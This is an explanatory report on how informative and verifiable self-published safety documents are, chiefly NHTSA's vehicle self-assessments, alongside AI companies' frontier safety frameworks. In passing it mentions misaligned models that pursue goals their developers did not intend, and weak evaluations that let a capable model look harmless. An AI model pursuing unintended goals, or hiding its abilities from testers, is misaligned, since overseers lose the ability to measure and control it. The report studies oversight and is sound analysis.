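# What self-published safety documents from self-driving and AI companies reveal to regulators and the public

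## The two kinds of self-published safety document

Self-driving vehicle companies and developers of the most capable AI models both publish accounts of their own safety work. In the United States, vehicle companies have published Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments (VSSAs) since 2017. Each VSSA describes how a company addresses 12 safety topics from federal guidance. AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks since 2023. Each framework sets out a company's policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

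In both kinds of document, the company chooses what to disclose, and it has an interest in looking safe. Regulators and the public therefore have to work out how much they can learn from what it publishes and which of its claims they can check.

### The Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment

The VSSA dates from September 2017, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, its new guidance for developers. The guidance replaced a federal policy from 2016. That policy contained a 15-point Safety Assessment for manufacturers, according to METRO Magazine's *U.S. DOT issues policy for testing, deployment of automated vehicles* (2016). The 2017 guidance covers automated driving systems (ADS), meaning hardware and software that does all of the driving, at least under set conditions. These systems are Levels 3 to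 5 on the scale set by SAE International, an engineering body. The guidance does not cover systems that steer and brake while a person watches the road.

NHTSA named 12 safety elements for companies to consider:

1. **System safety:** a disciplined design process, with analysis of hazards and software faults, that aims to keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk.
2. **Operational design domain:** the roads, places, speeds, weather and times of day for which the company designed the system.
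3. **Object and event detection and response:** how the system notices and reacts to other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals, work zones or a police officer directing traffic.
4. **Fallback:** how the vehicle reaches a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop outside the traffic lane, when something fails or it leaves its design domain.
5. **Validation methods:** the mix of simulation, test track and public road that the company uses to test the system.
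6. **Human machine interface:** the signals by which occupants, remote operators and other road users learn what the vehicle is doing.
7. **Vehicle cybersecurity:** protection against attack, and plans for responding to one.
8. **Crashworthiness:** protection of occupants in a crash and, for vehicles with nobody aboard, a body that does not do undue damage to what it hits.
9. **Post-crash behavior:** returning the vehicle to a safe state, for instance by shutting off the fuel pump, and repairing it properly before it goes back into service.
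10. **Data recording:** keeping enough data to reconstruct a crash, including whether the system or a person was driving.
11. **Consumer education and training:** teaching staff, dealers and users what the system can and cannot do.
12. **Federal, state and local laws:** following traffic law, and handling the odd case where safe driving means breaking it, such as crossing a double line to pass a broken-down car.

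For each element, NHTSA described goals and possible approaches but set no pass mark. It explained that no single standard existed for measuring a company's methods, so each company was free to devise its own. NHTSA encouraged companies to acknowledge, for each element, either that they had considered it during development or that it did not apply. It wanted concise information, not an exhaustive account, and it told companies to leave out confidential business information because the documents would be public.

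A VSSA has four stated purposes. It should demonstrate to the public, and particularly to states and consumers, that companies are:

- considering the safety aspects of their systems;
- communicating and collaborating with the Department of Transportation;
- encouraging the industry to establish its own safety norms; and
- building public trust through transparent testing and deployment.

None of the four purposes is to help a reader judge whether a particular vehicle is safe enough, and a company could serve all four without publishing any test results.

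A company writes its own VSSA and publishes it, usually on its own website. It can also send the document to NHTSA for inclusion in an online index, as NHTSA's *Paperwork Reduction Act Statement for the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* explains. NHTSA's guidance speaks of companies that "submit" a VSSA, but the document is not a filing that the agency reviews. The index is a list of links, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes it as a "pointer system". On the index page, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, NHTSA warns that a listing is not federal endorsement or approval. NHTSA removes a company's link if it goes dead, as Uber's and Argo AI's did. No company has to produce a VSSA, and one that does need not wait for a response to it before putting vehicles on the road.

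NHTSA's authority to investigate defects and manage recalls extends to automated driving, but that authority comes from statute and does not depend on VSSAs. NHTSA reported in 2025 that some states may consider a VSSA when they decide on permits, although in 2017 the agency had strongly urged states not to write the guidance into law.

The guidance is now nine years old, and its status is changing. In September 2026 the Department of Transportation released a national strategy that supersedes the department's policy statements on automated vehicles since 2016 and creates no binding duties itself, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). NHTSA has also begun the first major upgrade of its safety guidance for developers since 2017.

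### The frontier safety framework

In AI, the idea came from outside government. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September. The British government was preparing an international AI safety summit for early November and encouraged other developers to publish their policies beforehand, as it explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year.

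A few companies were already publishing safety frameworks when the British and South Korean governments announced, at a second summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all the signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

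The voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024) are fairly specific about what a framework should contain. Companies agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and state what they would do if a model reached one. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk low enough.

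Two provisions matter especially to outsiders. The signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not settle who should be able to assess this. They also promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society would justify. The commitments name nobody other than the company to weigh these considerations. Companies should share more detailed information with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. The VSSA has a similar gap, since NHTSA told vehicle companies to leave out business secrets.

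METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The frameworks differ a good deal, but most share the same parts.

A framework starts with the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to manage. Some companies cover more risks. Google DeepMind, for example, adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Cohere's list instead covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

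A **capability threshold** is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards must apply. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a person once connected to equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at High, and during development as well for models at Critical.

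Deciding whether a model has crossed such a line takes judgment. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra after internal tests and expert assessments. The decision is still difficult when a threshold includes numbers. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. These conditions are definite, but outsiders lack the payroll data and internal measurements needed to apply them.

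A weak test can make a capable model look harmless. Seven of the twelve companies commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they evaluate it.

**Safeguards** come in two main forms. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy and run. All twelve cover limits on use, such as filters that block dangerous requests or extra checks on who gets access.

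**Conditions for pausing.** As of December 2025, METR had found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Anthropic, whose framework was in both groups, dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

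**Governance.** All twelve frameworks provide for some form of accountability, inside or outside the company, and include some procedure for updates. Companies update them often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Anyone checking a promise in the policy first has to establish which version was in force at the time.

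A framework sets risk thresholds, and a system card, which some companies call a transparency report, reports whether a particular model crossed them. The card comes out with the model and also covers its tests, risks and safeguards. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged in the system card that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic has since added a third type of document, the Risk Report, in which it assesses the overall level of risk from its models.

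Some AI companies' safety documents are now required by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, though each company still writes its own.

### Informative and verifiable

In what follows, a document is *informative* if it would change what a careful outsider expects about the company's conduct or its product's safety. A claim is *verifiable* if it is specific enough to be false and someone outside the company can get the evidence that would show if it were.

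Some claims are easy to verify but uninformative. Anyone with the report can check the claim "Our report covers all 12 safety elements," but they learn very little about the vehicle from it. When a company admits a fault, the claim can be informative but hard to verify. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days late and that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders had no obvious way to confirm the second point, but a company has little reason to invent such a fault, and a careful reader would trust the affected test results somewhat less.

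Four questions help in judging any single claim:

1. Is it specific enough to be false?
2. Does the company name the evidence?
3. Can an outsider obtain that evidence?
4. Does anything follow if the claim is false?

The first of two invented examples from a vehicle company reads: "We test our vehicles rigorously and put them on the road only when we are confident that they are safe." Almost any amount of testing could pass for rigorous, and the company's confidence is a state of mind. The sentence therefore fails the first question, because it contains no claim definite enough to contradict, and the other three questions can't be applied to it.

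The second reads: "From January to June our driverless cars drove 4 million miles in Phoenix and had three crashes that injured someone; we publish the monthly mileage and a record of each crash, and we will suspend the service if an outside auditor finds an injury crash that we left out." A fourth injury crash would make this false, and the company names its evidence. Outsiders can obtain some of that evidence more easily than the rest. A researcher could compare the crash list with police records and with the reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required them to report certain crashes since 2021. The mileage is harder to check because it comes from the company's own logs. So the count of three is easier to verify than the rate of 0.75 injury crashes per million miles, which a reader would want to compare with the rate for human drivers. On the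 fourth question, the company does name a penalty, suspending the service, but it would have to impose that penalty on itself.

Real documents often fall between these two. *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments* (Williams, 2019), a talk by a NHTSA official, showed several passages on fallback from published VSSAs. One company had written that after a malfunction its vehicle would slow down, or pull over and stop, "as appropriate". Another listed the steps of its emergency stop: hazard lights on, horn on, steering held in its last position, and constant braking until the vehicle is at rest. The second passage is much better, and one recording of a car swerving during such a stop would refute it. But the company would normally hold that recording.

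### Descriptions and promises

The main difference between the two kinds of document is that a VSSA mostly describes a company's engineering practice, while a framework mostly contains promises about its future conduct. A VSSA covers how the company designs and tests the system and what the vehicle does when a part fails. In a framework, the company states what it will measure and what it will do if the results are bad.

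The two kinds of document have to be checked differently. A description of current practice is accurate or inaccurate when the company publishes it, and the evidence already exists, even if only the company can see it. Outsiders can check little about a conditional promise until its condition arises, and in a framework the condition is usually a threshold that the company itself measures. The company may also revise the promise before then.

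Readers also have to distinguish commitments from other statements. Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments", so missing one would be informative but would not break a commitment.

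The two kinds overlap. Frameworks also describe safeguards already in place, and some parts of a VSSA work much like promises. If a company writes that its cars drive only by day and only on city streets, a passer-by who films one on a freeway at night has evidence that the company broke its own limit.

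## What NHTSA's own records show about vehicle self-assessments

NHTSA does not grade VSSAs, but every few years it must report on them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get OMB's approval before collecting certain information from the public, and NHTSA treats the VSSA as such a collection even though companies need not send it anything. To renew the approval, NHTSA must estimate how many companies will publish a VSSA and how long each will take to write, and explain who uses the results. It did so in 2021 and 2025, and these filings are the best official record of how the scheme has worked.

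### How many companies have published one

In October 2024 NHTSA staff listed companies that had published a VSSA or might do so. They combined three public sources: the agency's VSSA index, California's list of companies with permits to test or deploy self-driving vehicles, and the companies that had filed crash reports under the Standing General Order. They then removed companies that no longer operated in the United States. Of the 59 that remained, 27 had a VSSA in the index, according to NHTSA's February 2025 Federal Register notice.

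That is 46 percent, but fewer companies had a document that anyone could read. Two of the 27 had only a web page about safety, and the links for another four were dead. NHTSA dated the other 21, which make up 36 percent of the list:

| Year | VSSAs |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 4 |
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 |
| 2024 | 4 |

The total of 59 is approximate. A company that tested outside California, had reported no crash and had published no VSSA would not appear in any of the three sources, so the true share of publishers could be lower. But the California list includes companies that only test with a driver on board, and some of those may have had little to write about yet. NHTSA did not expect all 32 remaining companies to publish within three years, partly because some were still immature.

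NHTSA first estimated in 2017 that 60 companies would each publish a VSSA every year. Its 2021 *Supporting Statement* kept the 60 companies but assumed one document from each every three years, or 20 a year. In 2025, NHTSA cut the estimate to four a year, the average for the previous three years. The estimate fell because the agency switched from assumptions based on the size of the industry to actual counts. Publication had not collapsed, since 2023 was the busiest year in the table.

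### An index of names without dates

By August 2026, NHTSA's index listed 26 companies with active links and nine whose links it had removed. The active list includes Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Nuro and May Mobility. The companies whose links were removed are Argo AI, AutoX, Local Motors, Locomation, Lyft, Robomart, TuSimple, Starsky Robotics and Uber. The index gives no publication dates, so readers have to look for them in the documents, which may not include them.

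The index is also a poor guide to which companies are in the business. Tesla, which began selling robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in 2025, is on neither list. The index still has active entries for Ike, a self-driving truck developer that Nuro bought in 2020, and for Apple, which gave up its car project in 2024. NHTSA removed Robomart's link, yet in summer 2026 the agency was reviewing the company's application to run a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. These oddities arise because NHTSA removes links when they stop working, not when a company shuts down.

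An entry in the index shows the public that a company once published something and has kept the page online. A missing entry shows even less, because publication is voluntary.

### What an old document can still tell a reader

In 2021, NHTSA knew of no company that had updated its VSSA. In 2025, it still knew of no full update by any of the 27 companies, although two had added an appendix on matters outside the 2017 guidance. It assumed that none of them would update their VSSAs in the following three years.

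NHTSA's records raise doubts about how closely it tracked VSSAs. *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments*, an undated release from after late 2018, names 12 companies that had already published one. The agency had counted 26 VSSAs by December 2020, but its 2025 table has only five from 2018 to 2020. Staff may have dropped many early publishers as defunct, though nine of the 12 in the release were still on the active list in 2026. Or the table may show the year of whatever document was behind each link in 2024, which would mean that some companies had replaced their first VSSA without NHTSA noticing. Either way, an outsider cannot use these records to determine what a given company was telling the public on a given date.

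This matters because the product keeps changing, as NHTSA has noted in discussing exemptions from federal safety standards. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency says it no longer wants to fix a single set of conditions when it exempts a self-driving vehicle. It argues that fixed conditions cannot keep up with the technology, because a small, low-speed service in one area can grow into one with entirely different capabilities. NHTSA therefore plans to issue operating terms that it can revise as the system develops. It took this approach when it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. Zoox was among the companies that had published a VSSA by the time of that early release.

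The same reasoning applies to a VSSA. Some of its contents go out of date slowly, such as the way a company analyzes hazards or the crash protection built into a particular vehicle body. A software release can change the operational design domain, the system's ability to detect objects and its behavior when something fails. In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA recommended software testing as part of every release, but it never asked companies to revise the VSSA when the software changed or to state which software version they were describing.

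A missing date also makes claims harder to check. A company may state that its cars drive only on city streets. A video of one on a freeway contradicts that statement only if the statement still applied when the video was filmed. If the document is five years old, the company may have since extended its service, with or without thorough testing.

The guidance behind the documents is also dated. *AV Freight Recommendations to NHTSA* (2024), from the freight working group of ITS America, an industry association, points out that the guidance's technical content had not changed since 2018, when there were no driverless deployments and tests still had safety drivers. By 2024, companies were carrying passengers and delivering food without human drivers.

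In 2021, NHTSA declined to set a schedule for publishing self-assessments. It reasoned that companies should publish as their systems develop, and that a fixed frequency might leave gaps in what the public knew. That is reasonable in principle, but over the next four years the agency did not learn of a single full update.

A company with an old VSSA may still be publishing safety information elsewhere. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its 2025 submission to the budget office, notes that some companies put safety information on their main websites and may revise it there from time to time. Those pages are probably a better starting point for learning about a company's current system.

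### Six hundred hours to write, one to read

NHTSA estimates that a company spends about 600 hours preparing and publishing a VSSA, at a labor cost of $70,596. It divides the time among the 12 elements as follows:

- 90 hours each for fallback, validation methods and data recording;
- 85 hours for federal, state and local laws;
- 45 hours each for object and event detection and response, and for consumer education and training;
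- 30 hours for system safety;
- 25 hours each for the operational design domain, human machine interface, cybersecurity, crashworthiness and post-crash behavior.

NHTSA assumed these time estimates rather than measuring how long the work took. It kept them in 2025 because nobody had told it they were wrong. The estimates cover only the writing, not the safety work itself, so system safety, which includes hazard analysis, can have a lower estimate than consumer education.

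In the 2021 version of the estimate, NHTSA allotted 520 hours to extracting material from a company's existing records and 80 to summarizing it for the public. Its first estimate had included another 835 hours per company for extra safety documentation that the guidance might prompt. The agency dropped those hours after concluding that documentation had not increased and that no company was documenting its safety work just for the VSSA. By NHTSA's account, then, the scheme has not led companies to keep better records. It also follows that companies with a serious safety program hold much fuller evidence than they publish, so an outsider who wants to check a VSSA lacks access to evidence that already exists.

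The government puts very little effort into VSSAs. In its 2025 submission, NHTSA expected a staff member to need less than an hour to read each one thoroughly and about two minutes to post the link. It estimated that the whole scheme would cost the government $256.24 a year. An hour is enough for an employee to stay informed but not to test a company's claims about fallback or validation, and NHTSA does not claim that it is.

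### Who uses them

NHTSA has mostly described how states intend to use VSSAs. In 2021 it reported that states with permit systems "planned to review" a VSSA before issuing a permit and expected to draw on it when dealing with police and emergency services. In the 2025 submission, NHTSA wrote that the same states "review the VSSA" before they issue a permit. The Federal Register notice from the same month uses more cautious wording, stating that some states "may consider" the information. Neither document names a state that had granted, refused or limited a permit because of a VSSA's contents.

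California is the only state that appears by name. Its motor vehicle department and highway patrol supported renewal in 2021, calling the VSSA a way to collect information from developers about their technology. Their support suggests that officials found the documents somewhat useful, but not that they relied on them for decisions.

The budget office also asks agencies how they have used the information. NHTSA answered that it uses VSSAs as a basis for research meetings with companies, where its staff learn more about development, testing and each company's safety case. This may be the most valuable use on record, because staff can ask questions that the document leaves open. But the public gets only the document, without those answers.

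The index received 33,832 page views between January 2018 and late December 2020, or about 31 a day. NHTSA has reported that consumer groups use the documents to assess risks and inform decisions, but it gave no example.

### The 2024–25 request for changes

NHTSA received three comments after announcing in October 2024 that it planned to renew its approval. One was about vehicle lighting. The other two, from organizations with long experience in road safety, supported the renewal but asked for more.

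The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, objected that the VSSA does not ask companies how they will help outsiders evaluate their safety on the road. It wanted NHTSA to stipulate that companies "describe how and where they will make crash and exposure data publicly available", separately from any reporting the law requires. Exposure data are mainly miles driven. Companies would not have had to put any data in the VSSA itself, but anyone could have checked whether they published the data where they said they would.

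NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy went further, writing that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient." She pointed to her agency's open recommendations that NHTSA make VSSAs mandatory and evaluate them continually.

NHTSA thanked both but made no changes. It replied that the VSSA follows the 2017 guidance, and that renewing an information collection does not extend to revising that guidance. It told the budget office more bluntly that changing the VSSA would require revising the guidance, and that "revisions are not underway". On evaluation, it maintained that VSSAs are not subject to federal approval.

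The procedural part of this reply is correct and explains why NHTSA could not make the change in the renewal. A renewal under the Paperwork Reduction Act is a request to continue an existing collection, and it would be an odd way to introduce a new duty for an entire industry. But NHTSA wrote the guidance, which is not binding, and could have opened a revision at any time since 2017. The limits of the renewal do not explain why the agency had no plans to make the change elsewhere.

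The reply is also hard to reconcile with NHTSA's February 2025 notice, which asked for comments on whether the information has practical utility and how to improve its quality, utility and clarity. IIHS had already offered an answer to that question. Yet one reason the agency gave for not changing the collection tool was that neither organization had addressed its estimate of the paperwork burden.

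The NTSB's two requests raise harder problems. Voluntary guidance cannot make a document compulsory, so NHTSA would have needed another legal instrument. It has some power to demand information. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes. Before that, it learned of such crashes from news reports, the police or companies that chose to tell it. NHTSA did not discuss in its reply whether a similar order could require a full self-assessment, which is a separate legal question.

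NHTSA's stronger argument against evaluating VSSAs, though not its first, was that it was still researching how to judge the safety performance of these vehicles objectively. Without an agreed standard, a federal verdict on a VSSA could falsely reassure the public. Stricter demands might also discourage companies that had not yet published one. Still, NHTSA could check whether a VSSA has a date, covers every element and names its evidence without deciding whether the vehicle is safe. The agency did not oppose evaluation in principle. In December 2024, with the renewal pending, it proposed AV STEP, a separate voluntary program for evaluating and overseeing self-driving vehicles, as Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* recounts.

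The renewal went through, and the current approval runs until 30 April 2028. The obstacle that NHTSA cited is also gone. In 2026 the agency began replacing the 2017 guidance one chapter at a time, with a year for public comment (NHTSA, *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*). The new text should cover remote operation, safety management systems, emergency responders and over-the-air software updates, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026). NHTSA's summary of the plan does not mention VSSAs, so it is unclear whether they will continue in their present form. IIHS has since asked the agency to require standardized mileage reports under its mandatory crash-reporting order.

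## What readers found in the text of vehicle self-assessments

NHTSA does not evaluate VSSAs, so the people who have read them critically are consumer advocates, transport analysts, trade journalists and a crash-investigation official who has discussed them in public. Most read a handful and gave an overall impression. No academic study appears to have scored the whole set against fixed criteria, although there are only about 30 documents and NHTSA gave every company the same 12 topics.

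### From three brochures to a scorecard

The most quoted complaint dates from the start of 2018, when Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, was the only company that had published a report. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, wrote in *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that Waymo's report "reads more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment", though he gave the company some credit for publishing anything at all.

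By September 2018 Simpson had safety documents from Waymo (43 pages), Ford (44) and GM (33) to judge, and his opinion had not improved. In *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports*, Laing (2018) reported his objection that none of them showed "what kinds of tests have been passed". Simpson attributed this to NHTSA's guidance, which set no real standard for the contents.

Simpson's criterion is reasonable, but it misses some useful material. Ford and GM both wrote that their test cars carried two people. A photograph of a test car with one person in it would have refuted that. The claim was also informative, since Uber added a second operator to its test cars after one killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. GM's statement about the future was much weaker. GM said it would keep its human testers until the cars "are capable of safe, fully driverless operation", and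 GM would decide when that was.

Traffic Technology Today, a trade magazine, compared the same three documents but focused on the companies' plans. All three companies were testing vehicles that could drive themselves within a mapped part of a city, and they intended to run taxi services instead of selling cars to individuals. The early services would keep to city streets with speeds under 40 mph. GM also promised to reduce congestion but did not explain how. A resident of one of these cities could therefore learn roughly where the cars would operate and how fast they would go, but not how well they drove.

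*Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018), from the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, compared Uber's new document with the five that came before it, focusing on whether the company explained how it would measure safety. Uber was the first to discuss measurement at any length. It cited a RAND Corporation study, done with Uber's support, that separates leading measures, such as how well a car obeys traffic law, from lagging measures, such as collisions. Leading measures are useful because they can be collected without waiting for a crash. But Uber did not develop a measurement framework of its own.

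The other companies had done less. Ford mentioned performance measurement once. Nuro, which builds delivery vehicles, wrote that it measured success "by how many people's lives are substantially improved by our products".

Uber also released an outside review of its safety culture by the law firm LeClair Ryan, which recommended changes to Uber's safety management, leadership, training and procedures. Recommendations from outsiders are more informative than most of what companies write about themselves. Uber published the review after a fatal crash, when it had a lot of trust to regain.

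Eno returned to the subject during the COVID-19 pandemic, when 19 companies had published. In *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*, it rated BMW's document among the most thorough so far. BMW was describing a Level 3 system, which drives on highways while the person behind the wheel does something else, but can ask that person to take over. BMW wrote only that the driver gets "several seconds" to do so. That leaves out most of what a reader needs to know, because a car at 65 mph covers about 290 feet in three seconds and 950 feet in ten. BMW may not have settled the figure yet, since it described studies with inexperienced users as part of its testing. Eno found that other companies' VSSAs were no more exact about the handover.

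Eno singled out two documents, Uber's and BMW's. NHTSA's index no longer links to Uber's and does not mention BMW.

In 2020 Ensar Becic, a project manager at the NTSB, the independent body that investigates accidents, gave a more balanced verdict. He had more assessments to judge from than Simpson, because 23 companies had published by then. "Some are quite detailed and technical," he told an industry symposium, "while some are marketing brochures." FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, which reported the remark, does not identify which documents he meant. Becic also pointed out that NHTSA's guidance contains no metrics that would let a developer tell whether it had met the goals for the 12 elements.

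EE Times Europe's *AV Safety-Report Scorecard Reveals Gaps in Information* (2021) was harsher. It concluded that the public did not have enough information to start trusting any self-driving company, and it mostly blamed NHTSA, which required no specific data and no standard format. It went too far in calling these reports the only safety information available, since California already required crash reports and yearly reports on how often the technology disengaged, and NHTSA had that summer ordered companies to report crashes. But it was right to criticize the lack of a standard format, because without common units, a person scoring the documents can record whether a company discusses a subject, but not whether its vehicles perform better than a competitor's.

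### NHTSA's example of what to write

NHTSA's own example helps to explain why the documents contain so few results. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* shows companies what they might write about one of the 12 elements, crashworthiness, for an imaginary vehicle with four seats and two large doors. The suggested entries include:

- a summary of crash simulations, component tests and physical tests;
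- a summary of the benchmarks for testing;
- a summary of measures to protect children, if the vehicle will carry them; and
- a summary of how the vehicle seeks to limit injuries to pedestrians.

The template has no entry for results, so a company could complete it by listing the crash tests it ran and the benchmarks it used, without disclosing whether the vehicle met those benchmarks.

NHTSA could have asked for results on crash protection more easily than on any other topic, because engineers have measured it for decades and the agency itself rates new cars on a five-star scale. In its second safety report, Zoox (2021), the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, wrote that it intended to provide the equivalent of five stars for every occupant, which is an aim rather than a test score. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) gives a result that anyone can look up. The robotaxi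 developer, which is backed by Hyundai, reports that its car, the IONIQ 5, earned the "Top Safety Pick +" rating from IIHS. That rating applies to the car and does not measure the software that drives it.

### Claims from Waymo, Zoox and Einride

Three companies on NHTSA's active list show how this works for the elements that concern the driving system itself. Waymo's claims below come from its September 2020 safety report (Waymo, 2020), and Zoox's come from its 2021 report. Einride, a Swedish company that makes electric trucks with no cab, published its VSSA in March 2026. Its claims come from the accompanying summary (Einride, 2026), which has less detail than the VSSA.

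| | Waymo | Zoox | Einride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | "In simulation, we drive around 20 million miles a day" | "We rigorously test and validate our autonomous driving technology" | "site acceptance testing prior to deployment" |
| Fallback | "If the primary braking system fails, we have a full secondary braking system" | If one main battery fails, the other powers everything "with no loss in vehicle function" | "automatic safe-state transitions when system or environmental limits are reached" |
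| Data recording | "we're able to analyze all available data, including video and other sensor data" | No section in the table of contents | Named as a topic, with no claim |

No company attaches a consequence to any of these claims being false, which answers the last of the four questions for judging a claim.

Under validation, Waymo gives a specific figure for simulated miles, but the evidence is in its own computer logs. A caption on the same page gives a smaller number, "up to 8 million simulated miles each day", which may be left over from an earlier edition. Outsiders can see the contradiction but can't find out which number was right. Even the correct total would not mean much, because a company could simulate 20 million miles on an empty road.

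Waymo is more helpful when it describes a left turn in Mesa, Arizona, where drivers face a flashing yellow arrow. It rebuilt the intersection in simulation and created thousands of variations, which it can rerun whenever the software changes. The example shows how the engineers work, but not how often the software got the turn wrong.

Zoox's sentence is too vague to contradict. Einride's claim is better because it would be false if the company put a truck to work at a customer's site without an acceptance test, and the customer would probably know. But Einride's summary does not give the test's pass criteria.

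Einride also writes that third parties have audited its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are acceptably safe. Outsiders can confirm part of this, since RISE, a Swedish research institute, has published an account of its work with the company. In August 2026, CCJ's *Einride taps TÜV SÜD to validate autonomous EV truck safety processes* (2026) reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD would also review Einride's safety management. This is the only claim in the table that involves giving someone outside the company access to the evidence. To rely on an audit, however, a reader needs to know which version of the truck the auditor examined, what was in scope and what problems turned up. The web page for Einride's VSSA, *The Autonomous Safety Report* (2026), goes further and describes the safety case as "validated by authorities across Europe and the US", but it does not name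 the authorities, so a reader would not know whom to ask.

Waymo says its car has a second braking system as a fallback. This claim is specific, and a mechanic with access to the car could check that the system exists. Measuring how well it stops the car would take a track test. The report describes a converted 2017 Chrysler minivan, so the claim may not apply to the cars Waymo runs today. Waymo is vaguer about what the car does after a failure, saying that the system picks "an appropriate response" according to the road, the traffic and the seriousness of the fault. That wording is very close to the weaker of the passages that a NHTSA official showed in 2019.

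Zoox's battery claim is the easiest in the table to test, because an engineer could disconnect one battery and see whether anything stopped working. But Zoox builds its robotaxis for its own fleet, so an independent laboratory can't simply buy one.

The same part of Zoox's report contains a much looser claim, that redundant systems let its vehicles operate safely "no matter what happens on the road". In July 2026 Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one did not recognize thick smoke and drove up to a burning site in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Zoox could fairly reply that it was writing about broken components, not smoke, but the sentence is so broad that a reader can't tell what would count against it.

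Einride does not define a "safe state" in its summary. The term would cover a heavy truck with nobody aboard stopping either on the shoulder or in the middle lane of a highway, though the risks are very different. Waabi (2023), another developer of self-driving trucks, made a stronger claim in its VSSA, that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition after "any single independent fault". One counterexample would refute that claim. Waabi also states elsewhere that it strives to be at least as safe as a licensed, unimpaired human driver, but this describes a goal, so no crash record would refute it.

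The passages on data recording are the weakest. Waymo claims that it can analyze the data that are available, which would be true whatever its cars recorded. It does not state in that section what the cars record, how long it keeps the data or who else may see them. Zoox's 2021 report has no section on the subject, although the company spreads its safety material over several publications, including its first report in 2018 and a later one on operations.

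A company could easily do better by writing that each car stores video and control data from the 30 seconds before any collision, records whether the system or a person was driving, and that the company gives this information to the police on request. Investigators could check each of these claims after a crash. They would also need the recordings to test the company's claims about fallback.

### More detailed documents since 2025

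VSSAs have changed more than NHTSA's records suggest. The agency knew of no full update, but Waymo's 2020 report was a new edition of the company's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), which Simpson had criticized. Both editions open with the same two sentences about the promise of self-driving vehicles.

Companies often organize recent documents around a safety case. The *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) from Aurora, a self-driving truck company, has separate parts on detecting faults, reaching a safe stop and tracking safety indicators. Motional describes a Safety Review Board that approves its safety cases and decides whether each software release can go ahead. Readers do not learn which releases, if any, the board has rejected.

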